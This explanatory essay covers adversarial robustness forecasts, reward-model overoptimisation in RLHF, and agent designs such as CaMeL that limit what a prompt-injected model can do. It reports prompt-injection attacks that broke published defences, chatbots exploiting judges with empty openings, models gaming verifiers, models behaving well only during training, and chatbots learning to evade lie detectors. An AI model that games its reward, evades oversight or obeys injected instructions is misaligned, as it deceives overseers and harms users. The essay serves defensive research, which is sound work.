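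Comparisons between individual models also suggest that capability does not strongly affect robustness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* notes that GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and more capable, but not correspondingly more robust. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities, but attacks succeeded against them at very different rates. Longer reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and hardly helped o3-mini.

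Believers in scale can answer that safety training consists of rules and examples, which a more capable model learns better. Some of the evidence fits. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5, then its most capable model, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, and Fable 5.1 has since improved on it. The probe in the new classifiers also depends on what the guarded model has learned. Used alone, it let through only about 1.4% of some 7,000 recorded attacks, nearly matching a separate classifier, so the model's internal activations must differ quite reliably between harmful and harmless exchanges. Defenders can use a better model's understanding this way, but they have to build the probe first.

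Better learning alone would not explain the results of the Shade test. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as less capable than its recent Opus and Mythos models, yet attacks on it succeeded about a thirtieth as often as attacks on Fable 5.1. Shade may have learned tricks that happen to work well on Fable, since Gray Swan did not retrain it for each model. Still, all these models come from one company that treats prompt injection as a priority, and attacks succeeded most often against the most capable one.

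The most capable Claude models do not consistently refuse more often, either. Without extra safeguards, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of openly malicious coding requests, Sonnet 5 refused 90.7% and Opus 5 refused 83.6%. But Opus 5 refused 93.8% of requests to misuse a computer's desktop, compared with 85.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 84.7% for Sonnet 5. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

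AISI warns that a more capable model can become easier to attack if the system monitoring it can't understand everything the model can. Cunningham and colleagues built their final classifier from a newer model than they used for their first, and they attribute most of a system's robustness to the classifier rather than the model it protects. If they are right, progress in AI helps the defender only if the company keeps using some of it to improve the classifier.

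## How past forecasts of robustness have fared

Few people have made numerical forecasts of how robust AI will be by a given date. The main ones come from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, announced in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021) on the blog Bounded Regret.

### The Hypermind contest

Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts on six questions from professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind. Two questions concerned geopolitics. The other four asked for the best score that any AI system would have reached on a benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One benchmark was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The others were MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and Something Something v2 (short videos to classify). Forecasters gave a probability distribution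 for each score. These were the central forecasts for the first date:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 too low |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 too high |

Robustness was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying, and other writers on AI safety have cited it as a sign that capabilities are advancing faster than safety. But the shortfall was modest. The robustness result was towards the edge of the forecasters' distribution but still plausible to them, while the MATH and MMLU results fell outside their 90% ranges.

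The miss looks worse when judged by predicted change. According to RobustBench, a classifier had already reached 66.6% in March 2021, before the contest opened. The forecasters expected a gain of about four points, but there was none. On MATH, they expected the best score to rise by about six points from 6.9%, but it rose by 43.

However, accuracy records improve in jumps, so a single date is a poor test of a forecast. The best classifier passed 70.4% in 2023, roughly a year later than forecast. The forecasters also had little reason to work hard, since the prize money came to about $20 per person for each forecast. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared forecasts for MATH and MMLU and ranked the Hypermind group last, behind AI experts and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus, but it did not score the robustness question.

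### Eight years of one benchmark

On the contest's three later dates, the CIFAR-10 record stood at 70.7%, 73.7% and 73.7%. A straight line from the 44.0% of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 classifier to the 66.6% of March 2021 would have reached 74% in June 2022 and 92% in June 2025. A curve through the same two points that flattens as it approaches 100% would still have reached 85% by June 2025. The Hypermind forecast for 2022 was below both trends, so the forecasters had expected progress to slow but not to stop.

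RobustBench's list also gives a rough idea of how many researchers were trying. The table counts its 98 defended classifiers by the date of the conference, journal or preprint that RobustBench gives for each:

| Year | New entries | Best robust accuracy by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 18 | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 25 | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 23 | 66.6% |
| 2022 | 17 | 66.6% |
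| 2023 | 4 | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 10 | 73.7% |
| 2025 to April 2026 | 0 | 73.7% |

The record hardly moved in 2021 and 2022, even though the list was still growing quickly. None of the 17 entries from 2022 beat the best one from March 2021, which suggests that the problem had become difficult. The record rose again in 2023, despite only four entries that year, after researchers began training on 50 million pictures from better image generators. Progress elsewhere in AI therefore helped robustness, but only because researchers used it for adversarial training.

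Lost interest better explains the standstill since 2024, as no new entries have appeared. Nasr and colleagues describe a general shift in the field towards attacks on language models. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. According to the scaling law for these classifiers, a hundred times the record-holder's compute would add about four points, and a thousand leading AI chips could supply that in several days. A large company could easily afford this, but may see little use for a more robust classifier of tiny images.

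The benchmark's ceiling of about 90% explains only part of the slowdown. The gap between the best classifier and the ceiling fell from 46 points in 2017 to 23 points in March 2021, halving in less than four years. Over the next five years, it shrank by only three-tenths. If the ceiling were the only cause, the gap should have kept shrinking at about the same proportional rate.

### Defences that did not last

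The CIFAR-10 record is unusual because its figures have mostly held up. Many other defences looked strong when announced but failed under proper attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) traces the pattern back to 2017, when Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded all ten methods they tested for detecting adversarial images.

A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on disrupting the gradient that attackers follow. A defence can do this by processing each picture with a step that has no usable gradient before passing it to the classifier.

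Athalye and colleagues got round this with a simple approximation. Write g for the processing step and f for the classifier. Since the processed picture g(x) looks much like the original x, the attacker can calculate the gradient as if g did nothing:

gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at g(x)

The attacker still runs the whole defence to get its output, and leaves g out only when choosing the next change. Some defences instead change each picture at random, so the gradient differs on every run. Against those, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. With these methods, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy. The two defences that didn't rely on disrupted gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and the better known, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy.

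New defences kept failing even after testing quickly improved, though careless testing might explain the earlier failures. In 2017 almost no one tested a new defence with attacks designed for it. By 2018 developers did so for about a third of defences, and by 2020 for nearly all. Yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all 13 of the recent defences they attacked in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), without needing new techniques. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. For all but one of the defences, the developers acknowledged that the new attacks worked.

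One of the 13 defences kept only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to a picture changed which signals were kept, so the gradient was useless to an attacker. RobustBench's standard attack reduced the accuracy of one classifier with this defence to 18.5%. Further attacks, including many runs of a search that doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 7.4%.

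The same thing happened with language models. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025 included "prompt sandwiching", which repeats the user's request after any outside text to keep the model focused on the request. A standard set of prompt injections succeeded about 1% of the time against defences of this kind. A search tailored to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time, partly by presenting the malicious task as a step needed to complete the user's request. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in a competition and succeeded in every scenario. Nasr and colleagues judged the testing of defences to be worse for language models than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier.

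| Attackers | Defences tested | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | 10 |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | 7, one of them partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 13 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12 | 12 |

Together these attackers broke 42 of 44 defences. They chose what to attack, so the true failure rate for published defences may be lower. The 2018 sample, in which seven of nine defences failed, is probably the fairest, because it covered every defence at one conference that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access and did not offer a mathematical proof. Tramèr and colleagues chose only defences that illustrated different ideas, but they reported on every one.

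### How unbroken defences distort a trend

A graph of announced results usually makes defences look more robust than they are. The newest points are the most misleading, because attackers have had years to test the old defences and perhaps only weeks to test the latest ones. Forecasts that extend the trend rely most on these newest, least reliable results.

The Hypermind question shows how much the choice of attack can matter. A defence presented in late 2021 scored 71.3% under the standard attack. If that figure had held up, the forecast of 70.4% would have been almost exactly right. But the defence was added to the classifier that already held the record of 66.6%, and images designed to fool that classifier often fooled the defended version too. When those images were included, the defended version's accuracy fell to 64.2%, slightly worse than without the defence.

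Another leaderboard, Papers With Code 2's archived *Adversarial Robustness on CIFAR-10*, lists a published result of 82.6% from December 2021. RobustBench doesn't include the classifier that achieved it, which contains a random element, as did some of the defences that failed in 2018. Measured against this result, the forecasters were 12 points too low. A straight line from Mądry and colleagues' result through this one would reach 100% around the end of 2023.

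Adversarial training has survived years of attacks, and its results have improved by 30 points, so someone who looked only at broken defences could miss this progress. A new version of a method that has held up deserves more trust than a new defence that only its inventors have attacked.

### Predictions about when robustness will be solved

In March 2023, Gleave and colleagues estimated in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that robustness had a 20% chance of being solved before transformative AI, a 45% chance of being solved later and a 35% chance of never being solved. They counted it as solved if systems were robust enough to prevent catastrophe. They thought an early solution could come from an unexpected insight or from gradual improvement alongside capabilities, but expected neither within a decade because the previous decade had brought so little progress.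 In 2022, a leading defence with a mathematical guarantee correctly classified 54.6% of ImageNet pictures when an attacker could make changes too small to see. AlexNet, an undefended network from 2012, had correctly classified 62% of unaltered pictures.

Nobody can score this forecast until transformative AI arrives, or ever confirm that robustness can "never" be solved. The absence of a catastrophe so far is not much evidence of success, because earlier systems may have been too weak to cause one even when attackers broke them. Events since 2023 fit the expectation of slow progress. The CIFAR-10 record has risen by three points, and although some deployed language models have become much harder to jailbreak, government testers still broke every system they tried up to October 2025. Someone who accepted the 20% in 2023 should probably give a lower figure now, because more than three years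 have passed without a solution, leaving less time before transformative AI unless they now expect it later.

Metaculus forecasters were more optimistic about images. Their question *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* concerns attackers who can submit any picture. Google researchers set a demanding version of this goal in 2018 with *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, which announced a contest to build a classifier that never makes a confident mistake. In December 2024, the median of 77 forecasts was 25 August 2026, with a quarter of the probability falling after July 2029.

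That median date has passed, and the prediction looks too early. In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concluded that no defence yet combined practical robustness, provable guarantees and the ability to work on large models. But a median leaves a 50% chance of a later date, so this miss alone is weak evidence about the forecasters' judgement.

By October 2025, Metaculus put the median forecast at 2 September 2026, only eight days later than it had been ten months earlier. A quarter of the probability still fell before 10 August 2024, although that date had passed more than a year earlier and the question was still open. Many of the 79 forecasters had evidently not updated their answers. If we remove the dates that had already passed and rescale the rest, the median moves to 2028 or 2029, so the published date made the forecasters look more optimistic than their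 distribution justified.

Optimistic predictions about jailbreaks rarely come with dates. Panfilov and colleagues' forecast that human attackers will become ineffective depends on how capable future models are, and it could be tested once models reach the scores they specified. Papers on new defences imply a prediction that could be tested sooner, because readers who are told that attacks almost never succeed expect later attacks to fail too. By that standard, the results first reported for most of the 12 defences tested in 2025 were very poor predictions.

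Forecasters have since become better at predicting capabilities. Epoch AI, a research group, helped score a survey in which 421 people predicted AI's progress to the end of 2025. The median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual top score was 40.7%. The survey had no question about a robustness benchmark, so it can't show whether forecasts of robustness have improved too. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its assessment of the risk that its models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The median forecaster gave this a 30% chance, and OpenAI did raise it. People who predict only how often jailbreaks succeed can therefore miss a large change in how much harm a successful one could do.

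### How to extrapolate from these results

A forecaster first has to choose a measure that can keep changing. The attack success rate on a fixed set of prompts soon falls close to zero, and then it can't distinguish a good defence from an excellent one. The expert hours or computing power needed for a successful attack can keep rising, but they are harder to measure, and two or three values are too few to show a trend. The forecast should also name in advance the leaderboard or tester that will settle it. The 2022 forecast could have been judged too high, nearly right or far too low, depending on which of three published figures for the same benchmark was used.

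The choice of attacker matters just as much. The CIFAR-10 record mostly uses a fixed set of attacks, so it measures how well new classifiers resist old methods. That is useful for comparing defences, but a company planning to rely on a system in 2030 needs to know how well it will resist the attackers of 2030. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on robustness testing, warns that rankings based on a fixed set of attacks may hold only until better attacks appear. It also cites work in which average robustness across attacks improved while accuracy under the worst attack fell below random guessing. A real attacker will use whichever attack works best, so the average is the wrong basis for a forecast.

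Finally, the same results can look like rapid progress or almost none, depending on whether the forecaster follows the level of robustness or its gap from ordinary performance. The figures below are for three record-holders on RobustBench:

| Classifier | Ordinary errors | Errors under attack | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 12.9% | 56.0% | 43.1 | 4.4 |
| March 2021 | 7.8% | 33.4% | 25.7 | 4.3 |
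| 2024 | 6.3% | 26.3% | 20.0 | 4.2 |

Errors under attack have fallen by more than half, and so has the gap in percentage points. But all three classifiers make a little over four errors under attack for every ordinary error, so the two kinds of error have fallen at almost the same proportional rate, despite years of work aimed specifically at robustness. The number of errors under attack is more useful for deciding whether a classifier is safe to use against attackers. The ratio is more useful for judging how much ordinary performance will mislead people about performance under attack, and it has barely changed on this benchmark.

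## Whether safety methods fail if their AI components can be fooled

Many AI safety methods rely on helper models, such as the reward models that score a chatbot's answers during training because people can't read them all. A chatbot can learn to fool the reward model without intending to, because training reinforces any answer that scores well, even if the reward model scored it highly by mistake.

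In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave and colleagues worry more about safety methods whose AI components can be fooled than about outsiders attacking a finished system. They argue that a well-meaning AI system that outsiders can trick is not necessarily dangerous, particularly if it can repair its own weaknesses. A weakness in one of the safety method's components is worse, because it can give the main system the wrong aims.

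### How a reward model comes under pressure

The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe in three steps. The chatbot writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score R that predicts these choices:

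chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

If answer A scores two points more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers with high scores.

The pressure arises in this last step. People compared answers the chatbot wrote before this training. As the chatbot changes, it writes answers unlike any that people have compared, and the reward model scores these less reliably. Some scores are too high, and training steers the chatbot towards the answers that get them. For example, if people usually preferred the longer answer, the reward model may give high scores for length alone, and the chatbot learns to ramble.

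The chatbot doesn't have to be clever to find such errors. Gleave and colleagues point out that their Go-playing adversary was winning decisively after 0.3% of KataGo's training time.

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score to keep the chatbot close to its original version:

training score = R − c · log(new probability of the answer / original probability)

A large c keeps the chatbot near the kinds of answer that people have judged, but also limits how much the chatbot can improve. The average of this logarithm over the chatbot's answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved the chatbot.

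### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this training continues. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the people. They trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices, and then trained a language model to score well with those. At first both scores rose. Later the score that the language model was training for kept rising while the stand-in's score, which represented true quality, fell. The true score followed

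true gain = d · (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α describes the early improvement, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors take over as training goes on.

With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7. It falls to 0.98 at d = 5 and to −1.5 at d = 10, where the language model is worse than before the training began. A developer who saw only the reward model's scores would think the language model was still improving.

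Larger reward models had a smaller β, which Gao and colleagues interpret as greater robustness, though *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* later found that robustness did not rise steadily with size. A language model with 6 billion parameters exploited its reward model about as much as one with 1.2 billion. But Gao and colleagues warn that neither was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formula may fail for models that are.

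A recent update concerns the amount of human data. For Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the best true gain that M comparisons can support is, up to a constant factor,

σ · √( 2 · min(K, log(pM)) )

where K is the KL divergence, σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes log(pM), more training adds nothing and may do harm. Each extra unit of K that a developer wants to use therefore takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons. If p is 1, raising the best gain by 10% from its level at 300,000 comparisons would take more than 4 million. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gain followed the predicted curve closely.

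All the comparisons in this study were collected before training began. Aouad and colleagues leave open what happens when developers collect new comparisons as the model changes.

### Which safety methods are most exposed

Gleave and colleagues rated several safety methods by how able the main system would be to exploit its helper and how much incentive it would have to do so. The ratings are their own judgements:

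| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and similar training on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

In scalable oversight, AI systems help people judge work that is too complex to judge alone, for instance by debating each other in front of a person. As in RLHF, the main system has a strong incentive to fool the helper because its reward depends on the helper's verdict.

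A system trained only to imitate human examples has no score to exploit, but it can't become much better than the people it copies. Iterated distillation and amplification is meant to overcome that limit. An imitating model divides a hard question among copies of itself, and developers train a new model to match the group's answers. The copies have a reason to avoid questions that would confuse them, but if one does go wrong, its answer can mislead the rest.

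Auditing tools inspect the main system without training it, so the system gets no reward for fooling them. But a company whose expensive new model fails an audit will probably adjust the training and try again instead of abandoning the model. If it does this often enough, it may end up selecting a model that passes the audit without being safe.

### The exchange between Greenblatt and Gleave

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed with this account in online comments. He argued that if a chatbot learns to exploit its reward model, the exploit will appear in the next answers that people compare. People will mark those answers down, and the reward model will learn from the correction. The reward model may still have many other weaknesses, but it only needs to be accurate about answers that the current chatbot writes. On this view, weak robustness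 just means that RLHF needs more human data.

Greenblatt also expected this cost to fall, because larger models learn from fewer examples and companies want to spend less on data. A chatbot that exploited its reward model would probably just write poor answers. Even simple models exploit their reward models, so companies would encounter the problem early and have a commercial reason to fix it.

Gleave accepted much of this for ordinary RLHF. At worst, the chatbot would move from one exploit to the next, which Gleave called "useless, but probably not that dangerous". But the extra data needed might grow linearly if the reward model generalises well from each correction, or exponentially if people have to correct most exploits one by one. If it grows exponentially, a developer would do just as well to drop the reward model and have people score the answers. Adversarial training had left models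 vulnerable even when researchers deliberately searched for weaknesses, and Gleave saw no reason why the incidental version in RLHF should do better.

Gleave also thought the trend towards needing less data might not last. RLHF mostly brings out abilities a model already has from earlier training, and teaching it to outperform every human at something could take far more feedback. Developers would then be tempted to rely on an exploitable reward model between batches of feedback. Greenblatt doubted this, because a model probably has to be smarter than the people whose writing it learns to predict. If so, bringing out existing abilities could be enough for superhuman performance.

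Gleave's other objection is harder to answer. Human feedback corrects an exploit only if people can recognise it, and scalable oversight is meant for tasks where they often can't. Greenblatt believed a similar argument still applied. Gleave suggested it might work if the helper learned to answer "I don't know" when an input looks suspicious, so that the oversight method could deal with those cases. This requires the helper to detect attacks, which may be easier than withstanding them but is still unsolved.

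By the end, Gleave had moved towards seeing the problem in ordinary RLHF as the cost of data. They agreed that long training against a reward model that never gets new data would fail without strong limits on how far the chatbot can change. They still disagreed about how high the cost of data is and about tasks that people can't judge.

They also differed on whether a period of rewarded cheating does lasting damage. Gleave worried that correcting a system that had learned to cheat might only teach it to cheat less visibly, and at one point called this kind of harm the central concern. In a later comment, Gleave was unsure whether there would be lasting damage. Greenblatt expected the side effects to be mostly harmless.

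To settle the question of cost, researchers could measure how much fresh human data it takes to keep the reward model accurate as the chatbot trains further and becomes more capable. Gao and colleagues' formula suggests a hopeful answer. If developers divide the training into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, it becomes

true gain = d · (α − β log(d / k))

In the example above, four stages would raise the true gain at d = 5 from 0.98 to 4.4. If k grows in proportion to d, the part in brackets stays constant and quality keeps improving, so the number of stages needed grows only linearly. But this assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage. The result for data collected in advance is exponential, as Gleave feared. Nobody has measured where large-scale training with fresh feedback falls between linear and exponential.

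Gleave proposed a related experiment in which the developer corrects the reward model whenever people catch the chatbot exploiting it, then returns the chatbot to its last saved version and trains it again. The chatbot would rarely keep what it learned from mistaken rewards, and the experiment would show how much extra data is needed to make up for weak robustness.

### Evidence since the exchange

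Wolf and colleagues came close to testing Greenblatt's argument by running RLHF for four rounds, with new comparisons in each. A larger model again stood in for people. The gap between apparent and true quality shrank with each round, as Greenblatt would expect, but true quality improved little after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth.

Even after the reward model was corrected, chatbots that continued from the previous round's version often failed to recover from early exploitation. Restarting from the original version was more reliable, which supports Gleave's idea of going back to an earlier version. But the chatbots had only 410 million parameters, and the experiment could not test what happens when the judges themselves are fooled.

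Greenblatt had also suggested avoiding the reward model by using direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot directly on people's comparisons of answers. Gleave guessed that the problem would persist in a hidden form. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) supports that guess. Performance, as judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' formula fitted this pattern well.

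Training models to reason has produced cruder failures. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model with 72 billion parameters judged whether another model's answers were correct. The model being trained stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge consistently rewarded. The researchers then made other judges more robust by training them on such examples. Greenblatt can fairly cite this as an obvious exploit that researchers noticed and fixed, but the judge's size had not prevented it.

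Other exploits are harder to notice. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found that models asked to infer a general rule from examples learned to write answers that passed the automatic check without doing the reasoning the check was meant to test. Developers may be able to catch some weaknesses by screening judges before they use them. To help with this, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examined which of a judge's flaws a model exploits in training.

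Newer evidence also counts against Greenblatt's view that the side effects of cheating are mostly harmless. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models trained where they could cheat sometimes developed unintended goals that went beyond cheating. Some also behaved well during training and badly afterwards. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) cites these findings as a reason to look for better oversight.

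Their own results, from a team that included Gleave, are more encouraging about scale. The team used a lie detector that reads a chatbot's internal activations. A careful labeller checked the answers it flagged, and a cheaper labeller judged the rest. In the simulation, the cheaper labeller preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, while the careful one preferred a flagged lie only 12% of the time. The team then trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train a chatbot.

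*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports that, with a detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of the trained chatbot's answers at 1 billion parameters but only 14% at 405 billion. Scale could have had the opposite effect, because a larger reward model might need fewer examples to learn that undetected lies are rewarded. The ability to learn from less data can therefore help a model learn to evade the detector as well as to be honest.

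Even the better figure shows how strong the pressure on a helper can be. The detector missed only 1% of lies before the training, but afterwards 14% of all answers were lies it missed. It also raised far too many false alarms when its training examples differed from the chatbot's task.

### When one failure is too many

Greenblatt's argument was about low-stakes settings, where no single mistake does much harm and people have time to correct it. If one bad answer could cause a catastrophe, a correction in the next round would come too late. Greenblatt agreed that adversarial training could be valuable in such cases. A reward model that was always right could prevent these failures by blocking dangerous outputs before they took effect.

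Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research tried to build something close to this in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). Ziegler described the task in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). A language model read three sentences of a story and had to write the next one without introducing a new injury, which stood in for a catastrophe. A classifier checked each proposed sentence and rejected any that seemed unsafe.

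The researchers trained the classifier on several rounds of adversarial examples. People first wrote examples by hand, then a program paraphrased the ones that fooled the classifier, and finally people used a software tool to help rewrite passages to fool it.

On ordinary stories, filtering reduced the share of sentences with new injuries from 2.4% to about 0.002%, or one in 50,000. Even at that rate, a system that wrote a million sentences would produce about 20 such sentences. To have a 99% chance of producing none, it would need a failure rate below one in 100 million, and confirming that rate by random testing would take about 300 million sentences without a failure.

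People looking for failures found them much sooner. With the tool, a contractor needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier, at a cost of about $8. Adversarial training doubled the time to 26 minutes without making the classifier worse on ordinary stories.

The team had hoped for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury. They later concluded in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022) that they had fallen well short. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random samples, and some of the remaining failures were egregious. They thought a better definition of the task or better training choices might have changed the result, so they did not take it as proof that the method can't work. They moved to simpler problems, where they expected to learn faster, rather than starting again with those changes.

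## How to build safety plans on components that can always be fooled

Redwood Research wanted a classifier that never failed and could not build one, but some safety plans don't need one. A bank can employ clerks who might fall for a fraudster, as long as no clerk can send a large payment alone and the bank can trace and reverse fraudulent payments. Designers of AI systems can likewise assume that each of their models will sometimes be fooled, and limit what attackers gain when that happens.

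Official advice on prompt injection already assumes that language models can be fooled. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), warned that developers may never be able to prevent it completely. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Web developers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, including both the user's request and any instruction hidden in an email. Developers can mark outside text or train the model to ignore instructions in it, which makes attacks harder but doesn't fully separate instructions from data.

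David C advises developers to assume that outsiders can always trick the model into misusing its authority. Ordinary software with fixed rules should limit what the model can do. Operators should also watch for failed actions, because attackers usually need several tries to succeed.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

One rule, which David C credits to an online discussion, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more power than that person. Strangers can't delete a user's files, so an assistant shouldn't be able to delete them while it reads a stranger's email.

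Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, apply a similar principle to agents. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that an agent able to take on any task can meet this standard with current language models, so they describe six narrower designs:

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still change |
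|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Which listed action it picks, if the attacker controls the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | The content of those actions, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
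| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside data without tools | The text that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program before any outside data arrive | The data that pass through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The first step, which still uses the request |

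How much usefulness an assistant loses depends on the task. An assistant that tells a user's regular collaborators about a holiday can plan every step in advance, so it loses little. One that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer use the results of one query to decide whether it needs another.

An assistant limited to a few permitted actions can still do damage. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that commits itself to searching for files and moving them. An instruction hidden in one file could lead it to find confidential documents and move them to a public drive.

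Designers can test whether software limits what a fooled model can do without inventing new attacks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation that assumes the attacker already controls the model. The researchers insert the harmful action directly and check whether the surrounding software blocks it. The result depends mainly on the software's rules, so a better way to fool the model would not overturn it.

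### How CaMeL handles one email

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines several of these designs. It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), in which the software developer Simon Willison suggested splitting an assistant into a planning model with tools and a reading model without them.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a small task. A user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which amounts to:

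1. message = the latest email
2. address = the reading model's answer to "find Bob's address in message"
3. send the reminder to address

The planning model has finished its work and never receives the email. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the three lines in order. It fetches the email and tags it with its source and who may read it. It then passes the email to the reading model, which has no tools and must return something in the format of an email address. The address inherits the email's tags because it came from the email.

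Suppose an attacker wrote the email and hid in it an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox. The instruction may fool the reading model, but that model can't send anything, and the program has no line that forwards the inbox. The attacker can still get the reading model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design had no defence against this, so a confidential document meant for Bob would have gone to the attacker. Before CaMeL's interpreter sends an email, it checks whether the user's settings list the address as trusted. If they don't, the user has to approve the email.

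The design guarantees that text in the email can't add steps to the program, but the data passing through those steps are only as safe as the rules and tags. In this example, the rule would let the reminder go to the wrong person if that person were a trusted contact. A user who sees too many requests for approval may also start approving them without reading.

CaMeL's restrictions prevent it from completing many ordinary tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that it completes 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for agents that face prompt injections. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that in a rerun of CaMeL with adapted code, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 59 for the rival. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching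 on CaMeL's rules about data halves its completion rate on banking tasks. The size of the loss depends heavily on the set-up, but a company would notice it in any of these tests.

### The core that still needs trust

CaMeL reduces the number of parts that have to be trustworthy, but the interpreter, the rules and the planning model still have to be. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that limiting privileges always leaves some trusted core, but argue that a small core is easier to secure than a large and complex system.

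The core can contain subtle errors, such as one Garby and colleagues found in how CaMeL tags data. The interpreter marks a variable as secret when a secret influences a change to it, but leaving a variable unchanged can also reveal a secret. For example, a program could set a variable to "rich" and change it to "not rich" if the user's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the variable doesn't change or get the secret tag, so the program can email it to anyone.

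An attacker who can only plant text in emails doesn't write the programs, which limits the danger. But Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL trusts whatever the user types, and users sometimes paste in text from elsewhere.

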